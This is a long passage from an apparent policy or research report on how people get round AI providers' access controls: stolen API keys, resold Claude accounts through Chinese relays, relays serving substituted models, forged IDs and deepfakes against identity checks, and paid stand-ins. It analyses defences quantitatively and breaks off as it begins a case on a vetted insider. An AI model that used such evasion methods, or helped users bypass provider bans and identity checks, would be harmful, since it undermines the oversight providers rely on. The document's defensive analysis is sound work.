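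The test concerns verified tiers only indirectly. A security tester might use an exempted key for one job and ask a cheaper AI service to debug the script that contains the key. Anyone who reads that service's traffic can then use the key and its exemption. The company that granted the exemption has done nothing wrong and sees only a valid key.

### Prices, guarantees and logs

Criminals have built a market around such thefts. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told the Financial Times in September 2026 that LLM-jacking had increased markedly that year. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, relayed that his researchers had found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on underground markets at discounts of up to 97%. The best ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month, which the largest discount would cut to $6.

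Hultquist worries that attackers get expensive models cheaply while their targets pay full price for the same tools for defense. He also described groups that install their own models on a victim's servers to use the computing power for free, as a Chinese espionage group did in one case. Such theft needs no exemption, and a company that runs a verified tier can do nothing about it.

Some sellers guarantee access. If the AI company bans a login, they replace it at no extra charge. The seller treats bans as a routine expense, and the buyer loses perhaps a few hours. The guarantee suggests that sellers have enough stolen logins to cover frequent bans. They might struggle to offer it for a verified tier with a few thousand users, because they could run out of replacements.

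Infostealer logs are a plausible source of that supply. Hudson Rock studied a shop where logs start at $0.25 and buyers must deposit at least $100 in cryptocurrency. Hudson Rock matched several of the advertised logs to its own records and found that some came from computers infected within the previous 24 hours. The operator claims to have tens of millions of logs and more than a billion accounts. Hudson Rock has not verified those figures or confirmed any completed sale.

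The shop adds AI-written profiles that describe who owns each computer, where that person works and which accounts might be worth buying. A buyer could get a front-desk computer at a Canadian eye clinic for $10, or one from the household of a defence contractor for $9. One listing, from the computer of an AI researcher in New Delhi, supposedly included working session tokens for Anthropic's Claude API. Hudson Rock could not establish what the tokens were or whether they worked.

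The search function may matter more for verified access than the prices do. Few people hold an exemption, so random thefts would rarely hit one of them. But someone who wants an exemption can search this shop in plain language for a type of workplace, and can look for a penetration tester's laptop as easily as a hospital's.

### What cancelling a key recovers

An owner can cancel a stolen key in seconds, so most of the loss depends on how long it takes to discover the theft and tell someone who can cancel the key.

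Replacing keys on a schedule limits that time even if nobody notices the theft. Nightly replacement can still leave a thief most of a day, as in an example from the ai.rud.is post (2026) on the ten-second thefts, where a key leaks at nine in the morning. If thefts happen at random moments, a stolen key lasts on average half the interval between replacements, which is 12 hours for nightly replacement and about 45 days for replacement every 90 days. The xAI key stayed valid for 59 days after the first warning. Cutting that to 12 hours would reduce a thief's use by about 99%, assuming steady use.

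Replacing keys nightly saves the owner a lot of money but does much less to protect an exemption. The average key would still last about as long as Mythos Preview could take to produce a working exploit, which is one night.

To do better, the owner has to notice the theft while it is happening. Microsoft discovered the Storm-2139 thefts because the thieves were making prohibited pictures, but it has not published when they first used a stolen key, so we don't know how long detection took. A thief who sends ordinary requests might show up only as a rise in use, and many companies do not yet know what normal use looks like. 凤凰网's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times report, quotes Hultquist as saying that a company that has just adopted AI may consider a sudden jump in computing perfectly normal.

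Decoy keys can help an owner detect a theft sooner. If the owner stores a decoy next to the real keys, a thief who takes them all cannot tell which is which, and one who tries them all within ten seconds sets off an alarm in that time. The owner's system could then automatically cancel every key on that server. This works only if the thief finds the decoy and tries it early. It doesn't help with keys that leaked from somewhere else or that the owner lent to a friend.

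The warning also has to reach the right person. GitGuardian's first message about the xAI key went to the employee who had leaked it, and nothing happened for two months. Even an attentive owner may hesitate to cancel a key, because doing so stops every program that depends on it unless someone first finds those programs and gives them a new key.

Cancelling the stolen key may also come too late to remove the thief. Some of the people who took Moore's decoys tried to keep their access by adding their own users to the Amazon accounts. In a real account, such a user would keep working after the owner cancelled the key, so the owner would have to search the account for anything the thief had added.

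The Storm-2139 relay also saved its pictures on a computer outside Azure, so cancelling keys did not affect them. Azure attaches a record of origin to each picture, which helped investigators trace many of them, but the group's software could remove that record.

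## Resold Claude accounts in China and the limits of banning them

Thieves who use stolen API keys depend on the owners not noticing. The trade in Claude access in China depends on this much less, because suppliers open many of the accounts to sell them. Anthropic keeps banning these accounts, but the trade continues. All the measurements come from ordinary accounts with no exemption.

### Why people buy from resellers

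Anthropic does not sell Claude in mainland China. Qian (2026) explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that a new customer needs a foreign phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, wrote the study for the newsletter ChinaTalk and relied partly on informal conversations.

Many Chinese programmers want Claude anyway. In a 2026 WIRED article, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers at several technology companies said they preferred it to Chinese models for writing code. Qian told the magazine that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones. The Chinese government has done little to stop the trade, although most relays have not completed the registration and security assessment that the law requires of AI services. Qian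 also said that a relay's legal risk grows with its size, which may be one reason the market has so many small operators.

The other attraction is the price. Anthropic charges API customers for each token (a fragment of a word), but its largest Claude Max plan costs a flat $200 a month and includes a usage allowance that would cost far more through the API. Few subscribers use all of it, so a relay can split one subscription among several customers.

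Qian found that relays usually charge one yuan, or about 14 cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. At that rate, a relay recovers the price of a $200 monthly subscription once its customers use about $1,400 worth of tokens at Anthropic's prices. Ten customers who each used $5 worth a day would reach $1,500 in a month, if the plan's limits allowed it.

Relays also get cheap access from free trial credits, other people's unused quotas, and discounts meant for companies or universities. Some accounts come from stolen credit cards, but Qian could not establish how many. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, based mainly on a Chinese forum thread. Lenhard found that resellers also get free access to models through companies' customer-support chatbots. Bans do little to help Anthropic here,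 because the account belongs to an honest business that would lose its chatbot.

### Who does what

Almost nobody in the trade runs the whole chain, according to Qian. Most people handle one or two steps and never meet the others.

| Role | What they provide | What a ban does to them |
|---|---|---|
| Account supplier | Claude accounts in bulk | Creates new orders |
| Identity broker | Phone numbers, or people and documents to pass an identity check | Creates new orders |
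| Relay | A server abroad that forwards requests through the accounts | Takes away one account from a pool |
| Storefront | Small packages of access, sold on Taobao or Telegram | Brings complaints and refunds |
| Buyer | Payment, usually by WeChat or Alipay | Interrupts work until the relay switches accounts |

The last column is an inference from the roles, but it helps explain why the trade survives. A ban costs the relay money but brings business to its suppliers, who can sell to another relay if this one closes. Qian reports that a banned relay can be running again within hours. Developers can also find alternatives in public lists that rank relays by price and uptime.

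Starting a relay takes little technical skill because free software handles most of the technical work. Lenhard found that most relays use two open-source programs, one-api and new-api, which spread requests over a pool of accounts and also have legitimate uses. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 of the 17 relays it identified used the same software. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

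Chinese developers describe a relay's income as "one fish, three meals". The first is the margin on cheap accounts. The second comes from sending requests to a weaker model than the customer paid for, or billing for more tokens than the customer used.

The third is the customers' data. A relay can read and store every prompt and reply, and records of programming work are useful for training other models. Several Chinese developers have said publicly that the cheap tokens only bring in customers and that the profit comes from these logs. Qian could not verify that relays sell the logs systematically or identify the buyers. She found several public datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin, but a vendor could have produced those without running a relay.

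### What the customers receive

A customer cannot see which model answered a request, and the relay controls the label on the reply. Researchers have therefore tried to identify models from their answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested three relays between September and December 2025, each with eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but not Claude. They used a program that asks set questions and compares the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 combinations of relay and model, the replies most closely matched a model other than the one advertised. Two relays sold GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, but gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

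The program seems accurate enough to support this result. When the researchers tested it on six services they had set up, three of them deliberately mislabelled, it wrongly flagged a correctly labelled service 3% of the time and missed a mislabelled one 5% of the time. At that false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 11 would be wrongly flagged. However, four of the 11 don't look like fraud. Their closest match was a larger or newer model than the one on sale, which suggests careless routing more than an attempt to save money.

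A relay can also run the right model badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a medical exam through Google's own service and about 37% through the three relays, although the program identified the correct model on all three. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays reduced how much reasoning the model could do. Qian cites this drop as evidence of widespread model swapping across 17 relays, but the researchers tested only three and found no sign that this model had been swapped.

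*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a different clue, facts that a model only half knows. Every good model knows the capital of France, and no model reliably knows the most obscure facts. For some questions between these extremes, one model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while others answer differently. In the paper's tests, models repeated their own earlier answers to such questions 84–93% of the time, while other models matched those answers only 44–79% of the time.

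The auditor first measures how often the official model disagrees with itself, then how often the relay disagrees with the official answers. If the official model contradicts itself on at most 15 of 100 questions, a relay serving the same model has less than a 1% chance of disagreeing on 25 or more, so 25 disagreements are good evidence that something has changed. The method detected all 155 substitutions that Fang and colleagues staged and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. It also flagged 7 of 28 real services, mostly ones selling expensive models.

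*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies known to have tested Claude on relays. It covers 20 relays that sold Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or both. The answers differed measurably from the official ones at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price were unrelated to these differences, a gap between the two groups at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time.

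Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy, but they compared only three relays. A cheap relay is probably the worse choice, though neither sample is large enough to settle it.

Wu and colleagues also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The researchers could check the account balance at one relay, which charged for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether that relay had added hidden text to the request or inflated the count.

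Either way, the added tokens can cancel out the discount. If a relay charges a tenth of the official price but adds 60,000 tokens to a 2,000-token request, the user pays for 62,000 input tokens, which costs 3.1 times as much as the original input would at the official price.

The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the original 36 relay-model pairs. Seven pairs gained or lost a flag, so the result of a single test does not stay reliable for long. The researchers chose relays with English websites that accepted a credit card or PayPal, and sent every request from the United States. These relays probably have different customers from relays that take yuan over WeChat.

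Checking which model a relay serves could become routine because one method costs only 0.3 to 4.8 cents per 250-request audit. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. The method has been tested only in the laboratory on known models, and a relay that changes the model's instructions can fail the test while serving the right model. A dishonest relay could also learn to recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

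These results mean that counting a relay's customers overstates the number of unintended holders of the model it advertises, because some customers are using a cheaper model that they could have had legally.

### How large the trade is

The best head count comes from Poison Claude, an English-language reseller. The login-security company Okta reports in *Free tokens for sale* that the service mistakenly left its user statistics open to anyone who requested them. The statistics listed 881 users, 872 of them active. It would be unusual for 99% of a service's customers to be active, so "active" may only mean that an account is open. Ecomagent, a second service with the same fault, had fewer than 1,000 users.

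Okta believes Chinese-language services are more numerous and much larger, but it gives no count. Poison Claude also says it runs on free credits from new Amazon cloud accounts, so its users may reach Claude through Amazon without an Anthropic account.

Estimates for China are weaker. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites one occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian district as saying that about six of its roughly 30 tenants resell access. Other outlets have since mentioned the same building, but their coverage isn't independent evidence. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats a South Korean newspaper's claim that China has tens of thousands of such businesses, without identifying who counted them.

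Qian mentions that Singapore, where many relays and private networks have servers, had the world's highest Claude use per person in April 2026. Traffic from China probably contributes to that, but Singapore is also rich and has many regional technology offices, so the ranking cannot show how much it contributes.

### Tighter rules and the sellers' answers

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Before that, a Chinese company could use Claude through a foreign subsidiary. In April 2026, Anthropic began running its ID and selfie check on some Claude users. According to Okta, Anthropic also built a system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, and later said it would remove the system because it had developed other methods. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company also works to disrupt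 the networks that relay access to China.

WIRED reports frequent complaints on Chinese social media from people who lost their accounts without warning despite using foreign phone numbers and payment cards. The bans may have helped the relays, since people who keep losing personal accounts have more reason to let someone else deal with the problem.

The sellers shifted to posing as more legitimate customers. DT Next, again relaying other outlets, describes resellers who set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon. A business contract can carry much more traffic than a personal subscription, and a selfie check on individual users does not apply to it.

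The April checks don't appear to have made accounts scarce, since scarcity should have raised prices and the discounts reported afterward were still steep. Qian, writing after the checks began, put the usual discount at 70–90%. In June, IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* repeated one forum user's claim of 93% off for Claude Opus. Poison Claude charged 5–15% of the official price in the summer, and in September Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) again put the discount on subscriptions at 70–90%.

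But the figures come from different sellers and were measured in different ways, and none is from before April. The checks also applied only to some users. The prices are therefore consistent both with identity checks that do nothing and with checks that would work if Anthropic applied them to everyone.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, people on Chinese social media immediately began sharing their impressions. They could use the model without a new leak because the relays and private accounts already existed.

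By November, some lawyers wanted the American government to step in. In the Lawfare article *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman, Dagher and Xiao (2026) call the resale illegal and argue that Washington already has the tools to go after the network. Any such tool has to reach a person, a server or a payment. Microsoft won court permission to seize a website in its lawsuit against Storm-2139, and American courts could authorize similar action against relays with servers or shell companies in the United States. An operator in Beijing who collects yuan through WeChat is much harder to reach, at least while the Chinese government tolerates the business.

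### What it takes to keep up with bans

To keep *N* accounts running when each lasts *W* days before a ban, a network has to open *N*/*W* new ones a day. In February 2026, Anthropic described a network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If each lasted ten days, the network would need more than 2,000 new accounts a day. The ten-day figure is an assumption, because no one has published the real lifetime.

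Sign-up is easy to automate, so two thousand a day is less than it sounds. Kirk reports more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with one AI video company in a month, or about 3,500 a day. Okta's technical report gives the same total for three years, or only 93 a day, so one of the two periods must be wrong. Neither report gives the number of attempts that succeeded.

Banning accounts twice as fast doubles the number the network must open. Whether that ends the business depends on what an account costs and earns. Suppose a new one costs $20 and brings in $5 a day:

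| Account lasts | New accounts a day | Daily cost | Daily income | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 2,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| 5 days | 4,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 days | 5,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| 2 days | 10,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | −$100,000 |

Halving an account's lifetime from ten days to five cuts the network's profit by two-thirds, but the network still makes money. It loses money only if accounts last less than four days, which is how long each one takes here to earn back its cost.

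Identity checks raise the cost of each account. If a broker's fee raised it from $20 to $50, the network would break even at ten days instead of four, so a ban after a week would cause a loss instead of leaving a profit. Checks and bans therefore strengthen each other, and a weak check combined with fast bans may do more than either one alone.

The network can respond by raising its prices. A relay that charges 14% of the official rate could double its price and still offer 72% off. If its customers stayed, the income per account would rise to $10 a day, enough to recover the account's $50 cost in five days. Relays could even charge more than the official price, because some customers cannot buy from Anthropic. Belyi (2026) reports in *Код вне доступа* that buyers in Russia overpay fraudsters for Claude accounts that may not work.

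Anthropic could find accounts faster by buying access from a relay, sending requests that each contain a unique phrase, and looking up which account delivered each one. If the relay spread requests at random over 20,000 accounts, 20,000 test requests would expose about 63% of them and cost $200 at a cent each. A careful relay would limit this exposure by tying each customer to a few accounts, and Anthropic would then have to pose as hundreds of customers.

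Okta recommends that AI companies make sign-up more expensive by requiring passkeys, which are logins tied to a physical device. It says it has not yet seen passkeys used in any sign-up fraud it tracks. However, Okta sells such logins, and fraudsters have had little reason to deal with passkeys while most companies do not require them. Okta concedes that passkeys would not stop a determined person, though they might raise the cost of the bulk accounts that relays depend on.

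Qian goes further and doubts the whole approach of monitoring and banning accounts. She argues that American companies do not control how the model runs for a relay's customers, and that a terrorist could hide behind a relay just as a programmer can. The second point is right, because Anthropic sees the relay's address and accounts, not the person using the relay. Someone could also split a dangerous project across many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious.

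If a relay really passes requests to Claude, the model still runs on servers where Anthropic's refusals and filters apply, whoever is asking. But Anthropic can no longer identify the person or enforce a ban. That loss is tolerable for ordinary access because the refusals remain. On a verified-access tier, where the refusals are looser, a relay would defeat the main protection left, which is the ability to identify and ban users.

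### Verified accounts in the resale market

None of these investigations reports a verified cyber account for sale. Poison Claude and Ecomagent list only ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.8. This is weak evidence that no such accounts are on the market, since none of the investigators describes looking for them and a seller would have reason to keep one off a public price list.

Verified access is also a poor fit for a relay's business. Most of its customers want cheap programming help and gain little from fewer refusals. An account that many strangers use for attack code would draw Anthropic's attention, and the relay would lose its most expensive account first.

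Replacing a verified account is also much slower, because a small firm without accreditations needs a business registration at least a year old. To keep ten such accounts running, each lasting 30 days, a reseller would use up about 120 firms a year and would have to register each one at least a year before using it. Bans should therefore work far better against fake security firms than against ordinary accounts.

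A reseller could avoid most of that expense by buying a login from someone at a real firm. The price would be whatever that person would accept, and a relay could spread it over all the customers willing to pay for fewer refusals.

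## Forged documents and deepfakes against identity checks

Someone who wants a verified account but cannot buy a login from a real firm has to pass the identity check, either with a false identity or with a real person's help. Nobody appears to have documented this at a verified-access tier, so the evidence comes from a website that sold fake documents, mostly useful at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and from US government tests of identity-checking software.

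### What a remote check compares

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote check into three parts. One program inspects a picture of the identity document, another compares the portrait on it with a selfie, and a third looks for signs that the camera saw a printed photo or a mask instead of a living face. Specialists call this third part presentation attack detection, and most companies call it a liveness check. Passive liveness checks examine a picture already taken, while active ones ask the user to blink or turn their head. A company can also look up the applicant in outside records, such as a business register or the files of the office that issued the document.

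The document program can judge only whether the picture looks like a genuine document of its type, not whether a government issued it. The face comparison protects well against someone using a stranger's passport, but not against a forged passport with the forger's own portrait, because the two faces match. The liveness check doesn't help either, since the forger is a living person in front of a camera. Stopping him depends on the document program and the outside records.

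A lookup at the issuing office would expose an invented passport number, but it would miss a fake that copies a real person's details unless the office also compared the portraits.

### OnlyFake

The website OnlyFake sold images of fake identity documents. Yurii Nazarenko ran it from about 2021 to 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. Customers could order driving licences for all 50 US states, US passports, Social Security cards, and passports of about 56 other countries. The images could look like flat scans or photos of a document lying on a table. Customers paid in cryptocurrency and could buy packages of up to 1,000 images.

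In February 2024, journalists tested OnlyFake, a site that then charged $15 per fake ID, for 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs*. They obtained a convincing California driving licence and used another of the site's fakes to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. PetaPixel's *‘OnlyFake’ is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included* (2024) identifies the second fake as a British passport, and Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* reports that it worked on the first try.

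One success doesn't establish the pass rate, since a check that stopped 95% of fakes would still let one in 20 through on the first attempt. OKX's check may also have been unusually weak. The company later pleaded guilty to breaking US anti-money-laundering laws, and the U.S. Department of Justice said OKX had known that people in the United States could easily open accounts despite its official ban. A company that tolerated this probably did not examine passports closely.

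The seller claimed to make up to 20,000 documents a day. Prosecutors put the total for the site's whole life at at least about 10,000, which he could have made in half a day at that rate. Their minimum may be far too low. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, equal to sales of 80,000 documents at $15 each, though part of that sum could reflect a rise in the value of the cryptocurrency he received.

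OnlyFake went offline soon after the journalists' report, 404 Media noted at the time, but undercover FBI agents were able to buy five documents from it in May and June 2024. Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025, and he pleaded guilty in February 2026 to a charge that carries up to 15 years in prison. According to Brush (2026), in *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*, a Manhattan judge decided in June that the year he had already spent in jail was enough.

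By November he was free and living in Asia, where Cox interviewed him for *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (2026). Cox reports that OnlyFake's customers included North Korean IT workers with false identities, that the site inspired copycats, and that the FBI shut down some of its competitors.

The prosecution did nothing about the documents already sold. Nobody can cancel a picture of a nonexistent passport the way an owner can cancel a stolen API key. Each company that accepted one has to find the account itself, and there is no public count of those accounts.

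### How often document checks are wrong

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most useful public tests. In an earlier round it tested 12 document-checking systems but withheld the error rates to avoid helping fraudsters. Biometric Update reported that Arun Vemury, who works on the tests at DHS, called the rates "quite large".

DHS published more results from its next round, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, which Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) places between July 2025 and January 2026. Five of the seven document systems accepted more fakes than the department's threshold allowed, and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Two vendors, Microblink and Incode, disclosed their results, which appear in Biometric Update's *Identy biometric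 PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

The last two columns of this table apply the error rates to an invented batch of 10,000 applications, 100 of them forged:

| System | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Forgers admitted | Honest applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | 1 | 312 |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% | 14 | 59 |
| Unnamed system | over 10% | over 97% | over 10 | over 9,600 |

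The unnamed system did worse than chance, because it was more than three times as likely to accept a fake as a genuine document. Microblink, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, claims that nearly half the systems did no better than chance.

A company that replaced Incode's system with Microblink's would stop 13 more forgers in this batch and reject about 250 more honest people, or roughly 20 for each extra forger stopped. That is a poor trade for an ordinary chatbot subscription, but it looks better for a tier that provides working attack code, especially if staff review the rejections.

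These rates may not apply to applicants worldwide. Biometric Update says the test documents came from Maryland and California, while Microblink cites more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Neither account mentions foreign passports, which were a large part of OnlyFake's range.

The tests may also miss the kind of fake that OnlyFake sold. DHS got its fraudulent documents with the help of a Homeland Security Investigations laboratory, so many were probably physical counterfeits instead of generated pictures. The OKX test did use a generated picture, but it dates from February 2024. According to Cox, the service began with hand-edited documents, then used automatically filled templates and later added generative AI. Newer image generators have almost certainly overtaken the service, so the test is now a poor guide to how well forgers or identity checks would perform.

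According to Biometric Update, DHS recommended systems with error rates below 10%, and the US standards agency NIST adopted that recommendation in its digital identity guidance. A system can therefore meet the guidance and still accept almost one fake in ten.

### Faces, masks and injected video

Software is better at comparing faces. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested 16 systems for its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), using 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. Ten systems met all of the department's thresholds. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system wrongly matched people of similar demographics 11 times as often as people in general. Even so, the vendor Shufti reported only 50 false matches in 250,000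 comparisons of similar people, or one in 5,000. An impostor who searched for a close lookalike could expect better odds.

Liveness checks had mixed results in the Rally. One of the 18 systems, from Identy.io, accepted none of the attacks but wrongly rejected 6% of genuine users, above the 5% threshold. Even a system that stops all the attacks in a 300-attack test could still let through about 1% in the long run.

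The Identy.io result also doesn't cover every deepfake. The DHS error rates are for presentation attacks, which show something to the camera, such as a print or a mask. In an injection attack, software feeds a fake video to the identity check as though the camera had recorded it. A company that buys a system with a perfect score on the DHS test still doesn't know how many injected videos would get through.

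This gap matters more as fake video improves. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026) notes that AI systems can now turn a still photo into a convincing video and produce selfies of invented people holding invented documents. It also cites a 700% rise in deepfake incidents at financial technology companies in 2023, or eight times as many recorded incidents as the year before. The percentage depends partly on how hard companies looked and how few cases they had found earlier.

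### Honest applicants turned away

Howard and colleagues measured how often nine commercial liveness checks rejected genuine people. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on three phones, some in office light, some in near darkness, and some through an app that took the picture automatically. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users, and the researchers counted a system as acceptable if it rejected fewer than 3% of them on every phone.

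Seven of the nine systems met that standard in office light, four met it with the automatic app, and only one met it in near darkness. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in the dark it rejected 66% of iPhone users and only 4% of Samsung users, so an applicant's phone could decide the result. The researchers estimate that a typical system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 2.8% with the automatic app and 5.4% in near darkness.

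The study tested only genuine people, so better fakes have not made its results obsolete. The results could still become outdated if vendors tighten their systems against newer fakes, because tighter systems would probably reject more genuine people.

Wrongful rejections also add up when a check has several parts. Suppose an applicant has to pass Microblink's document check, Identy.io's liveness check and Paravision's face comparison. Paravision reported wrongly rejecting fewer than 0.08% of genuine matches. If the errors are independent, about 9% of honest applicants would fail at least one part on the first attempt, even though each product is among the best in its test.

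Some people are much more likely to fail document checks than others. DHS found in its earlier round that accuracy depended on which state had issued the ID and which phone took the picture. An applicant with a rare or recently redesigned document may therefore fail every time, regardless of the average accuracy.

Blind people have trouble with several steps because they have to photograph a document and position their face without seeing the screen, and they may not know that the room is too dark. Oommen and Sharma studied these barriers in US government services through 219 Reddit posts and interviews with 16 blind or low-vision people. The posts included 34 about inaccessible verification and 52 about failed logins. These counts reflect which problems people discuss and don't measure how often blind applicants fail.

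Many blind people get help from relatives, carers or volunteers, which can mean showing them passwords and personal documents. A blind security tester might have to share her login with a helper to pass a check meant to prevent account sharing.

A company can offer another way to prove identity, but it has to be practical. In early 2025, the US Social Security Administration planned to make many people who could not verify their identity online visit an office. In 35 states, more than 10% of older people live over 45 miles from the nearest one. After protests, the agency exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare. An AI company has no network of offices, so it would need something like a video call with trained staff. Anthropic's programme avoids part of the problem because one application covers the whole organisation, so testers other than the applicant may never need to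 take a selfie for it.

### Three tries at a check that stops 95%

*Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that criminals can attack an online check cheaply, in private and repeatedly. The error rate for a single attempt therefore understates the risk. If a check stops 95% of forged applications and tries are independent, a forger's chance of getting in at least once is about 14% after three tries (1 − 0.95³) and slightly over 50% after 14.

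Repeated tries also widen the gap between products. If the rates from the DHS test applied, a forger with three tries would have a 2.6% chance of getting past Microblink's document check and a 36% chance of getting past Incode's.

Allowing only one try would bring the 14% back down to 5%, but a company can enforce that limit only if it knows that two applications come from the same person. The table assumes that the company has some chance of recognising a returning forger before each new try, and that it shuts him out for good when it does:

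| Chance of recognising him | Gets in within 3 tries | Gets in within 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 64% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

Even a company that recognises a returning forger only half the time keeps his chance of passing below 10%, however often he tries. Linking applications therefore does more against a persistent forger than modestly improving the check. Without linking, cutting the error rate from 5% to 3% would still leave him a 46% chance over 20 tries.

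Document numbers are a weak way to link applications from the same forger. OpenAI's 90-day limit on reusing an ID costs him very little if a new ID with a new number costs $15. His face is harder to replace. If he puts his own portrait on every document to match his selfie, the company receives the same face each time. He could use a deepfake instead, but it would have to pass the liveness check.

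Linking applicants by face can also flag innocent people. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 10,000, and the company compares each new applicant with 1,000 people it has rejected. An honest applicant then has almost a 10% chance of being wrongly matched with at least one of them. The company would need a much stricter match threshold for this search, or a second clue such as the same phone or payment card. It would also have to store the faces of everyone it rejected, many of whom are honest.

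Real tries are not independent either. If a check always misses one kind of fake and always catches the others, repeating the same kind gains the forger nothing, and his chance stays at 5%. But he can learn from each rejection and change his approach, which would raise his chance above 14%. A company can slow that down by not explaining its decisions, but then honest applicants who are rejected won't know what to fix.

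Honest applicants also need repeat tries. If 9% of them fail each try by bad luck, allowing three tries instead of one cuts the share turned away from 9% to under 0.1%. Extra tries do not help someone whose document the software cannot read or who cannot see the screen. A sensible compromise is to allow two or three linked tries and then send the case to a person.

### Real people paid to pass

A buyer can avoid forgery entirely by paying a real person to pass the check and hand over the account. The identity brokers in the Chinese resale trade supply such people. Their documents are genuine, their faces match, and any records held elsewhere confirm their details. Even a perfect forgery detector would correctly approve them, because the deception begins only when they give away the login.

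Better forgery detection makes these stand-ins more attractive. If a check accepts 5% of fakes, a forger who can keep trying needs 20 documents on average, which would cost $300 at OnlyFake's price. At Microblink's 0.88%, he would need about 114, costing around $1,700. If a stand-in charges $30, as in the earlier example of resold accounts, a buyer would hire one in either case. Accepting fewer fakes would then stop almost nobody who knew where to find a stand-in.

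Limits on reusing a document work much better against stand-ins, who verify with their own documents, than against forgers. A stand-in normally has one valid passport and one face, so a rule of one account per person forces a reseller to find a new person for every account. Banks have the same problem with mule accounts, which people open or lend to handle someone else's money.

The company can also repeat the selfie check after the account has been sold. The buyer then has to find the stand-in again, and the stand-in may have disappeared or may ask for more money. At $30 each, monthly checks would add $360 a year to the cost of an account. That could put a relay that sells cheap access out of business, but it would do little to deter someone who wanted a single working exploit.

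It is harder to hire a stand-in to pass the identity checks for a verified-access tier than for an ordinary account. Almost anyone with a passport can pass a selfie check, but a stand-in who also meets Anthropic's requirements for a small penetration-testing firm is a working security professional, who would risk their career and charge much more.

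## Vetted security professionals who sold or misused what they had

In two recent American cases, security professionals with long careers and respected employers took that risk. They sold what their jobs gave them access to, or joined the criminals they were paid to fight. Neither case involved an AI exemption, but verified-access tiers are meant for people with backgrounds like theirs, so the cases test how reliably a person's profession and employer show that they can be trusted.

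### Peter Williams and the eight exploits

Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, finds flaws in phones, browsers and other products and writes exploits for them. Many of these exploits are zero-days, which attack flaws the product's maker has had no chance to fix. Trenchant sells only to the US government and selected allies.

Peter Williams, an Australian, seemed well suited to this work. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that he worked at what is now the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, where his team tested products before the government allowed them on classified networks. In 2016 he joined one of the two firms that L3Harris later merged into Trenchant, and in October 2024 he became Trenchant's general manager. According to The Nightly's *Peter Williams*, the Directorate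 declined to tell reporters whether he still held a security clearance, so it is unclear when anyone last vetted him.

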